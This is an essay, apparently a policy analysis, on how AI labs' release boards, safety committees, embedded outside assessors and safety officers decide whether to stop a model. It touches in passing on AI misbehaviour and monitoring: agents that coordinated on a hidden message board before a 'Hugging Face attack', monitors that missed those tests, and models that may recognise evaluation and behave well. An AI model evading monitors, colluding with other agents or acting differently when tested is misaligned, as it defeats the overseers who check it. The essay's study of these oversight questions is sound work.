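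If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, releasing it when it is unsafe seems well over 36 times as bad as stopping it unnecessarily, so the stricter rule is justified. A majority vote is enough for a model that might give rude answers. The figure of 36 also depends on how many models are unsafe. If half of them were, an unsafe release would need to be only four times as bad as an unnecessary stop to justify the stricter rule. A board could reasonably let a single member stop a model that has crossed its highest threshold and decide on the rest by majority vote.

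Letting any one member stop a release becomes impractical on a large board. If reviewers judge independently and each is right about 80% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, at least one member of a ten-person board would object to 89% of safe models. Under the same assumptions, majority voting becomes more accurate as members join. Five reviewers voting by majority would stop 94.2% of unsafe models and only 5.8% of safe ones.

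A board can get some of the benefits of both rules by treating one member's objection as a one-week stop that lapses unless a majority renews it. Suppose a week of further tests raised each reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 90%, and the reviewers then reconsidered the question afresh. The board would hold back about 96% of unsafe models and only 1.4% of safe ones beyond the week. The initial stop would still delay nearly half of the safe models by at least a week. In practice, reviewers who have objected publicly don't reconsider entirely afresh, so the gain would be smaller.

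Schuett and colleagues point out that a majority can mean most of the members or most of those present. On a board of ten with seven present, the first requires six votes and the second only four. When the majority is counted against the whole board, every absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against the motion. Suppose that two members of a five-person committee step aside because they own shares in a supplier. The other three must then be unanimous to reach a majority of the whole committee, so any one of them can block a release that needs the committee's approval, or prevent a veto if the release goes ahead unless the committee vetoes it. Conflicts of interest can therefore change the result even when the members concerned properly abstain.

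### When all three read the same briefing

All these figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Often they don't, because they read the same summary from the same team. If the summary leaves out an alarming test result, all three may miss it.

In the extreme case, all three reviewers adopt the briefing's conclusion, and the briefing is as accurate as each of them was before. They then always vote the same way, so under any voting rule the board is only as accurate as a single reviewer. A middle case, in which they follow the briefing half of the time and judge independently the other half, may be more realistic. The table gives the share of unsafe models stopped, followed by the share of safe models stopped.

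| Rule for stopping a release | Separate judgments | Same briefing half the time | Same briefing always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 99.2% / 48.8% | 89.6% / 34.4% | 80% / 20% |
| A majority | 89.6% / 10.4% | 84.8% / 15.2% | 80% / 20% |
| All three | 51.2% / 0.8% | 65.6% / 10.4% | 80% / 20% |

When any one reviewer can stop a release, shared briefings do the most harm to the board's most important task, catching unsafe models. The board misses 0.8% of unsafe models when reviewers judge separately, but 10.4%, or 13 times as many, when they share a briefing half of the time. A company that gave every member a veto but showed them all the same slides would have much less protection than it believed.

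A unanimous vote to release also deserves less trust when the reviewers all followed the same briefing, which the minutes might not show. If one model in ten is unsafe and three reviewers clear a model independently, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about one in 577. If all three followed one briefing, the chance falls only to about one in 37.

It would help to have one member read the raw test results, or an outside evaluator's report, before seeing the company's summary, but adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same slides would not help. Members could also write down their judgments before they meet, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. The staff criticisms that accompany Anthropic's draft Risk Reports give the chief executive and the safety officer a second view of the evidence, though both views come from company employees.

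## What the board knows and who tells it

When every member of a release board reads the same briefing, the person who writes it has much of the board's power. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

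### Why an uninformed superior says yes

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose among several projects that look alike at first, at least one of which would be terrible for both of them. Each can work to find out what the projects are worth. If the superior succeeds, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, and she does best to accept it. His favourite is probably worth something to her because their interests partly overlap. Rejecting everything would gain her nothing, and choosing for herself would mean guessing and risking disaster.

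Suppose a superior has formal authority over every decision but learns the facts 20% of the time, while her subordinate independently learns them 90% of the time. The subordinate's choice prevails whenever he knows the facts and she doesn't, which is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the time.

Subordinates gain real authority when their superior is overloaded or a decision is urgent. They also gain it when several superiors share the supervision, because each is tempted to leave the work to the others. All three conditions apply to a committee of part-time directors considering a launch that is days away.

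In the model, closer supervision gives the subordinate less reason to investigate. If the superior's chance of learning the facts rises from 20% to 60%, the subordinate's findings matter in at most 40% of cases instead of 80%, so he has half as much to gain from investigating. This would be worrying at an AI company, where the managers' own staff run most of the safety tests. An approval right reduces the problem, since managers then need evidence to get a launch approved.

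The model also assumes that an uninformed superior gains, on average, by accepting the proposal, which may not be true of a safety committee. In the earlier example, one model in ten was unsafe and each reviewer was right 80% of the time. Out of every 100 models, managers with that accuracy would put forward 72 safe ones and two unsafe ones. A committee that knew nothing more should approve them all unless releasing an unsafe model is more than 36 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If the managers put forward every model regardless, that threshold falls to nine times. An uninformed committee can therefore reasonably defer to managers about ordinary products. When a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the committee should refuse or, better, ask for more evidence.

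### What OpenAI's committee has to work with

Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that besides formally requesting a delay twice, the committee had often asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, calls it encouraging. But outsiders don't know who prepared the answers, or whether anyone independent of management checked them.

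In November 2025 the committee had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain still found no public sign of staff dedicated to oversight. The OpenAI Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but it had no chief executive, and its known hires worked on grants and general operations. *OpenAI Report Card* later repeated the doubts about the committee's staffing but relied on Not For Private Gain's earlier work, which Whitmer co-wrote. The criticism therefore comes largely from one group.

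The committee may have help despite the lack of public evidence, since the company could be lending it staff. However, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, not oversight. Even so, a chair who thinks of the Foundation this way may see little need for it to employ people who check the company's work.

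The company supplies the Foundation with staff and resources under the Support and Services Agreement, which also covers information and access to employees. OpenAI has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether a committee member may call an engineer directly or has to go through the engineer's manager.

OpenAI has also promised California and Delaware a public report on its mission at least once a year. It had published none by September 2026, when the first was nearly due. Not For Private Gain called for the report to give figures for the committee's funding, staff and access to OpenAI's technology, so that outsiders could compare them from year to year. It also called on OpenAI to explain how it had kept the committee informed of safety incidents. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but that oversight would show only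 what the directors learned after the attack.

### Ways around management

The simplest remedy is for the committee to have its own staff. A few engineers who could read raw test results and repeat some of the tests would make it more likely to learn the facts for itself. The Foundation can afford them, as its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. It should hire them directly, because employees on loan from the company would expect to return to the managers they had been checking, and give them a budget that the company's executives can't cut. Few people have the necessary skills, though, and these engineers would still depend on the company's records and on permission to see them.

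*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, by Jonas Schuett, argues that internal auditors could find ineffective risk management and be a point of contact for whistleblowers. Auditors could routinely check whether the automated monitors cover every test. The monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and an auditor could have discovered this without suspecting an attack.

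Auditors usually measure practice against rules, so they are less useful where a company has no rule or a poor one. They are also employees, and reporting to the board protects them from executives only if the directors support them. Schuett accepts that an audit function might not be enough, but thinks companies should not skip such an obvious first step.

Another remedy is to require staff to report certain incidents to the committee within, say, a day, without needing a manager's permission. Under such a rule, OpenAI's committee could have learned about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack, though probably not in May, because the team that noticed the board then didn't recognize its significance.

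The number of reports might be manageable. ITPro reported that California's attorney general counted 80 incidents at OpenAI that he said showed a loss of control. If they all happened within a year, the committee would have received about three reports every two weeks. A small team could examine that many, though volunteers without staff would struggle.

Directors also need to know how long the testers had. METR complained that it had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models released in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers from METR and Redwood Research at first had only two days on site at OpenAI, then returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent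 at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but the number of days is easy to check.

A release board could refuse to begin its review until outside testers had worked on the model for a minimum period, perhaps three weeks. The period should start when their access works, because a tester who waited a week for a password would otherwise have only two weeks to test. If the company then changed the model substantially, the testers would have to repeat some of the tests.

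Giving testers more time just before launch would still leave a lot untested. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version. By then the company may have used the model internally for months. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which testers can't examine by sending questions to a model. A longer test also doesn't help much if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well throughout.

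Finally, researchers could contact the directors themselves. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. According to the letter, Balesni had discussed such work with board members and senior executives before his dismissal. So there was informal contact between researchers and directors, but such contact is fragile when people are unsure what the company allows.

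A written right to contact the committee in confidence would be more reliable. Directors would then hear from the most worried staff, and some of those worries would be mistaken or lack context. This is another reason for the committee to have technical staff, who could investigate a complaint before the directors acted on it.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

An embedded assessor can combine technical skill, time inside the company and a view that doesn't come from management. OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had given METR broader access.

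| Assessor | Company | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Only employees whom OpenAI has approved can discuss the work freely |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers that run alone |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models in internal use only |
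| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Anthropic | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | It can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |

Apollo has the largest team whose size is public. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see code, training data, and records of the models' reasoning and rewards, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

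This last promise is useful but difficult to enforce. The most embarrassing evidence about a model will often also be commercially sensitive, for example if a valuable training method taught the model to deceive. OpenAI could then cite commercial sensitivity, the permitted reason for withholding evidence, and Apollo could not prove that the real reason was embarrassment.

OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how a redaction affects its conclusions. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo found a serious problem and that OpenAI had the evidence for it removed.

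Another rule covers what employees tell the assessors. Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a week. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it (called attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

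There is a reasonable case for attestation, because an employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and a false claim in an independent report would be unfair to the company. But some of the most useful things employees know leave no record, such as a manager's remark that nobody should write up a bad result. Apollo could hear about such a remark from three people and still be unable to publish it without OpenAI's confirmation.

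Employees outside the approved group are harder to reach. The US public broadcaster NPR reported that if one of them approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. A nervous employee would probably not continue after that. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally.

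METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour it had proposed, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Within the one training run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader study of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope.

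Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it does less to help the directors judge whether they can trust management.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Most criticism of the November agreements is that they fall short of that promise.

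Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack matters because people often mention a problem to colleagues before they put it in a report. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the access, saying it was deep and covered the tools and models most important for judging safety claims.

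Transluce, one of OpenAI's own partners, largely settles the question. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access that outside evaluators have not generally had, but adds that it is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce has an interest in the pilot looking worthwhile, so this admission is more persuasive than a critic's complaint. Altman had not kept his promise by November, though he may still do so in a later phase, since OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships.

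Anthropic has come much closer. It has given six METR employees laptops, desks at the company, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI's pre-approved list for Apollo works in nearly the opposite way.

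This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, so Anthropic's promise of broad access depended on that one organisation.

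Reuters reported that in negotiations before the October agreement on wider access, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. That fear is legitimate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the companies' case that some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see it but publish reasoned conclusions rather than the information itself.

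Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably decline to renew the invitation. OpenAI has similar influence over its assessors from Transluce. It must approve each of them and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could also use it to keep out critics. To protect its independence, Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

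Even with unlimited access, an assessor who has six weeks may be able to read only a small fraction of the records personally. The METR and Redwood investigators had so much material on the Hugging Face attack that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

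### Whether the findings reach anyone who can stop a model

An outside assessor can improve a safety committee's information only if the committee receives the findings, and receives them before it decides. Transluce's agreement is clear on the first point. The committee will get the complete, unredacted findings, including results Transluce can't publish about models used only internally. OpenAI's directors will therefore have technical evidence that managers neither wrote nor edited.

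If Transluce and OpenAI disagree over access or redactions, the dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. Transluce will also report publicly which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. Managers who refuse a request can therefore expect their directors to hear about it.

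The pilot's weakness is its timing. It runs for six weeks from early December 2026 and studies a set of tests rather than a particular launch. Under Transluce's published terms, OpenAI doesn't have to hold back a model until the report is finished. If OpenAI launched one in week five, the directors would still have to rely on management's account of the tests. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, should come closer to meeting the committee's needs because Transluce expects to receive information on how test results affect release decisions.

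METR publishes its assessments of Anthropic, so the company's directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read them. They would also need to see whatever the company had redacted. When the Trust requests an outside review of a Risk Report, it could use METR's doubts to decide which parts to question.

At either company, the directors could require managers to send them each assessor's findings in full and to answer any serious finding in writing before the next release. An assessor who found something urgent should be able to tell a director the same day. The directors would still decide whether to launch, but they could no longer approve a launch without knowing that an outsider had found a serious problem. The committee would need someone who can read a technical report and judge, in the days before a launch, whether management's answer deals with the findings. On OpenAI's committee,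 Kolter and Christiano have the expertise to do this themselves, but both are part-time directors.

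## What a safety officer gains or loses by saying no

A safety officer may fully understand the evidence and still approve a dangerous model because they would lose too much by refusing. Those losses are obvious and immediate, while the benefit of refusing is that an accident doesn't happen.

When a safety officer at an AI company refuses a release, colleagues can count the weeks of delay and know who caused them, but they can't tell whether the refusal prevented a disaster or held back a harmless model. The officer's pay and prospects depend on those colleagues. Thiokol's engineers would have had a similar problem if their managers had stood by their first recommendation in January 1986, which was not to launch Challenger in the cold. The shuttle would have flown on a warmer day and probably come home safely. Nobody would have known that the engineers had saved seven lives, and NASA would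 have remembered them for delaying a flight over thin data about rubber seals.

Approving a model usually looks like good judgment in hindsight, even if the decision was reckless. If each of ten models has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, an officer who approves all ten has about a 90% chance of seeing none.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A safety officer owns $4 million of shares in her company, and delaying its next model would lower their value by 5%, so saying no would cost her $200,000. Saying no also carries a 10% chance that she will lose her job, which is worth $1 million to her. That adds an expected cost of $100,000, bringing the total expected cost to $300,000.

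If she says yes, there is a 1% chance of a scandal that would cost her $5 million in legal bills and lost earnings, so the expected cost is $50,000. An officer who thought only of her own finances would approve the model unless the chance of a scandal rose above 6%.

Paying her entirely in cash would remove the $200,000 loss on her shares, but a refusal would still cost her $100,000. Approving costs her $50,000, so she would still approve. Protection from dismissal would not be enough by itself either. If it cut her chance of losing the job to 2%, a refusal would still cost her $220,000. With both changes, a refusal would cost her $20,000, and she would do better to say no.

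| Terms of employment | Cost of saying no | She refuses if the chance of a scandal is above |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, no protection | $300,000 | 6% |
| Shares, protection from dismissal | $220,000 | 4.4% |
| Cash, no protection | $100,000 | 2% |
| Cash, protection from dismissal | $20,000 | 0.4% |
| No personal cost at all | $0 | 0% |

The last row is a problem too. Suppose a delay would cost the company and its customers $50 million, while an accident would cost the world $10 billion. Refusing then makes sense whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.5%. An officer with cash pay and a protected job would refuse at close to that threshold. But an officer who loses nothing by a needless stop would refuse even if the chance were one in 10,000, because approving the model would cost her an expected $500 and refusing would cost her nothing. Her refusal would cost the company and its customers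 $50 million to avoid an expected harm of $1 million.

Real officers care about more than money, and someone with strong convictions might refuse at a 1% chance of scandal on any terms. But the example also overstates the financial risk of saying yes, because it assumes that the person who approved the model is always blamed for a scandal. If she escaped blame for half of all scandals because they came to light after she had left, saying yes would cost her $25,000, and on ordinary terms she would approve anything with less than a 12% chance of a scandal.

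Shares can encourage caution if the officer can't sell them for years, since an accident would reduce their value. But their value can't fall below zero, and most of the $10 billion in harm would affect people who own no shares.

### Risk officers at banks

Banks have for decades employed chief risk officers, who are in a similar position. They work alongside traders and executives whose bonuses may grow with the risks they take. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2010) describes how awkward the job was before the crash of 2007–08. Banks were earning returns on equity of around 30%, and a risk officer who insisted on caution would have left shareholders with less than they could get from a rival bank, which is hard to justify to investors. In a survey of 500 senior managers cited in the paper, 76% of risk managers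 felt that their work still carried the stigma of a support function.

Ellul and Yerramilli (*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, 2012) tested whether banks that gave risk officers more standing took fewer dangerous risks. They studied 72 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and combined six facts about each into a yearly index. Four concerned the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the directors' risk committee had an independent member with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

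The study measured tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference, its tail risk the following year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the method. That would reduce an average fall of 4.7% to between about 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that link disappeared after a more careful adjustment for bank size.

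The study is better evidence about an officer's rank than about pay. US companies have to disclose the pay of only their five top earners, and the risk officer was among them in about one in five cases. If a bank's risk officer was outside the top five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-highest earner. They left shares and options out of the officer's pay, but they did not test whether officers with more cash and fewer shares behaved differently.

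Having an officer wasn't enough to prevent the crisis. All of the banks had one by 2008, when the crisis was at its worst, up from 40% in 1994.

Aebi and colleagues looked at whom a bank's risk officer reported to. They had this information for 85 banks, whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they compared share returns with those of banks where the officer reported to neither the board of directors nor the chief executive. Returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

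These differences are very large, but only seven banks had an officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of either result. The figures come from a first draft. The journal version, *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), repeats the main finding for share returns and return on equity, but its abstract omits the claim about return on assets.

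Having the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference in the draft's full sample of 372 banks. This fits badly with the importance Ellul and Yerramilli give to rank. A senior title may help little when the chief executive still controls the officer's career.

### Why the correlation may mislead

Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. If so, a powerful officer is a sign of the bank's caution rather than its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Their attitude to risk seems to have changed little.

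The bias could instead make strong officers look less useful than they are, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a strong officer to control them.

Ellul and Yerramilli's result held when they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a bank's lasting culture. But after a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Their further tests suggest that such changes in attitude to risk don't explain the whole result, although they admit that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

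The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, allowed a better test because it forced some banks to change. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a study of the results by the economists Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen. Using data from 2005 to 2018, they compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied when the law passed. For committees, they also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to do the same for officers.

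The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis. The new committees and officers significantly lowered risk in 3% of them, significantly raised it in 14%, and had no significant effect in the other 83%. Chance alone could easily produce a figure as low as 3%. They conclude that the requirement had no significant causal effect on risk.

They had considered beforehand why this might happen. Banks might treat the requirement as a nuisance, or appoint officers who weren't qualified to catch serious problems. Some might even take more risk because they trusted the new officer to monitor it.

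The study is a good reason to doubt that creating the post does much by itself. It is weaker evidence about officers with secure jobs and the right pay, because it did not separate them from other officers. According to an earlier working paper on the same question, *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, the officer was supposed to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee. A bank could therefore comply while the chief executive still supervised the officer.

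The timing of the Dodd-Frank study may also have hidden a benefit. An officer who mainly prevents rare disasters will seem to achieve little in quiet years, and Ellul and Yerramilli's results were stronger during the financial crisis. Still, the study measured bad loans and everyday swings in share prices as well as extreme losses, so a large effect should have appeared in at least one of them.

The directors' actions may matter more than the post. *Risk governance*, a study of US banks under stricter supervision, found a strong association between directors' "risk appetite practices" and both performance and tail risk. These practices involve deciding how much risk the bank is willing to take. This is another correlation, with the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. But an agreed limit could plausibly help a safety officer, who could then refuse a model by pointing to a decision the directors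 had already made, and would take less of the blame.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A safety officer relies on researchers to run the tests and notice when something is wrong. These researchers usually have less power than the officer and are easier to dismiss. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three such researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then wrote to the directors' committee.

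Korbak was METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his account of his firing. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason OpenAI gave was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason only orally, without telling him what he had said or when. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

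Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. They also deny being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They write that the leak had undermined their work, so they had no motive for it.

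Wang's case concerned an executive's inbox, which she had permission to use for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it punished the three for their views. On 1 October it said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. A research executive told staff on 7 October that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. On 9 October, after the letter had appeared, OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a longer reply that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that they would continue to forgive mistakes made in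 good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the reply.

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that the company was still developing its policies during it, and that Korbak followed the policies as they then stood. They also mention an allegation about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

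OpenAI has not published its evidence, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. Privacy is normally fair to the employee, but it is a weaker reason for withholding evidence when the employees have gone public. But a full account of the breach might reveal the information OpenAI was trying to protect. Outsiders can't tell whether the company dismissed three people for serious misconduct, for minor breaches it would have overlooked in less outspoken staff, or for their opinions.

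In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, though with a narrower task than METR had proposed. The researchers had feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.

The three researchers also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up. This could happen even if OpenAI was right about all three. A colleague who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and will probably avoid some that the company would welcome. The researchers note that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, so open disagreement was common before the dismissals. There is no similar count from afterwards, and the evidence that employees have become less willing to speak up comes mostly from the three. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their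 dismissals in open letter*, Wang said that OpenAI's leaders were claiming to agree strongly with the letter. That agreement won't help a nervous employee much until the company writes down what staff may share and with whom.

### Reporting a problem, or resigning over it

Wang also said they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. OpenAI reportedly dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had left in the months up to May 2024.

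Safety staff who resign in protest can warn the public, but they lose their say in the company's later decisions. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, said when he resigned that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Outsiders could not easily have learned this otherwise. But OpenAI closed the team the same week, and Leike had no say over what replaced it.

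Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said he gave up equity to be free to criticise the company after leaving. This made his criticism more believable, since people rarely give up a large sum for a complaint they don't mean. But most employees will not make that sacrifice, so a company that asks for it will hear little criticism.

An internal channel, such as Anthropic's anonymous one, lets people report a problem and keep their jobs. But if only four people knew about a failed test, managers can guess who reported it, even if the report was anonymous. The person who receives the report therefore shouldn't control those four people's careers, and the company should promise not to try to identify the source.

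An investigation by directors doesn't help if staff can't speak to them safely. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and soon reinstated him, an investigation cleared him to stay. According to Transformer, the Washington Post reported that employees had no way to give the investigators relevant information confidentially.

Anonymous reports would not have helped Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR under his own name. People in such roles need written permission that states which documents they may share, whom they may speak to and which subjects they must avoid. Rules will sometimes fail to cover a new situation, as may have happened in the summer of 2026. An employee who asks for a ruling and gets no answer within a day or two should be able to rely on their own reasonable judgment.

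A company must still be able to act against real leaks. Safety researchers know how to get around a model's safeguards, so one careless or malicious person could do a lot of damage. The company could suspend an employee's access at once but delay dismissal until the directors' safety committee had seen the evidence and heard the employee's side. The committee might have two weeks to object. This would be slower than OpenAI's dismissals, but the employee could do little harm without access, and colleagues would know that someone other than the manager the employee had criticised had examined the case. The law also protects some disclosures, though a company can promise more protection than the law requires.

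### Pay, tenure and exit

The research on banks offers only weak guidance about a safety officer's contract. It suggests that seniority and reporting directly to the board may help, and that a post without real backing may achieve nothing. The case for cash pay and job security rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

The officer should receive a fixed cash salary close to those of the top executives, with no bonus tied to launches or revenue. When it appoints the officer, the company could buy their existing shares at the latest valuation. This might be expensive, because someone who gives up shares in a fast-growing AI company will want a lot of cash for them. Buying the shares would be pointless if the company promised new ones when the officer moved to another job there, so it should commit to paying the officer in cash rather than shares for the first few years after the move.

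Part of the officer's salary could stay in a separate account for five years. The officer would lose it if an independent inquiry found that they had ignored or hidden evidence of danger. They could then lose money for a reckless approval even if the harm appeared after they had left. The amount should be modest, because a large one would push the officer towards refusing everything.

The officer should also face some consequence for needless refusals. Reviewers from outside management could examine the officer's approvals and refusals once a year and judge whether the reasons were sound given what the officer knew at the time. They shouldn't count a refusal as a mistake merely because no accident followed, since a refusal that prevented an accident would look the same. Poor reasoning year after year could justify ending the appointment.

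Otherwise the officer should have a fixed term of several years and the same protection from dismissal as a German data protection officer, and the company should need the directors' agreement to end the term early.

Severance pay can protect an officer about as well as a rule that makes her dismissal less likely. In the invented example, she had a 10% chance of losing a job worth $1 million. If the company owed her $800,000 whenever it dismissed her without proving serious misconduct, dismissal would leave her $200,000 worse off, and her expected loss would be $20,000. A rule that cut the chance of dismissal to 2% would give the same expected loss. But with severance she wouldn't have to prove why the company dismissed her, which is often impossible when managers give their reasons orally.

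The officer should get the same payment for resigning after executives override a written refusal. An officer who wanted to leave anyway might try to provoke an override, so the payment should depend on the directors first receiving the refusal and its reasons. The directors would then know about the dispute before the model was released.

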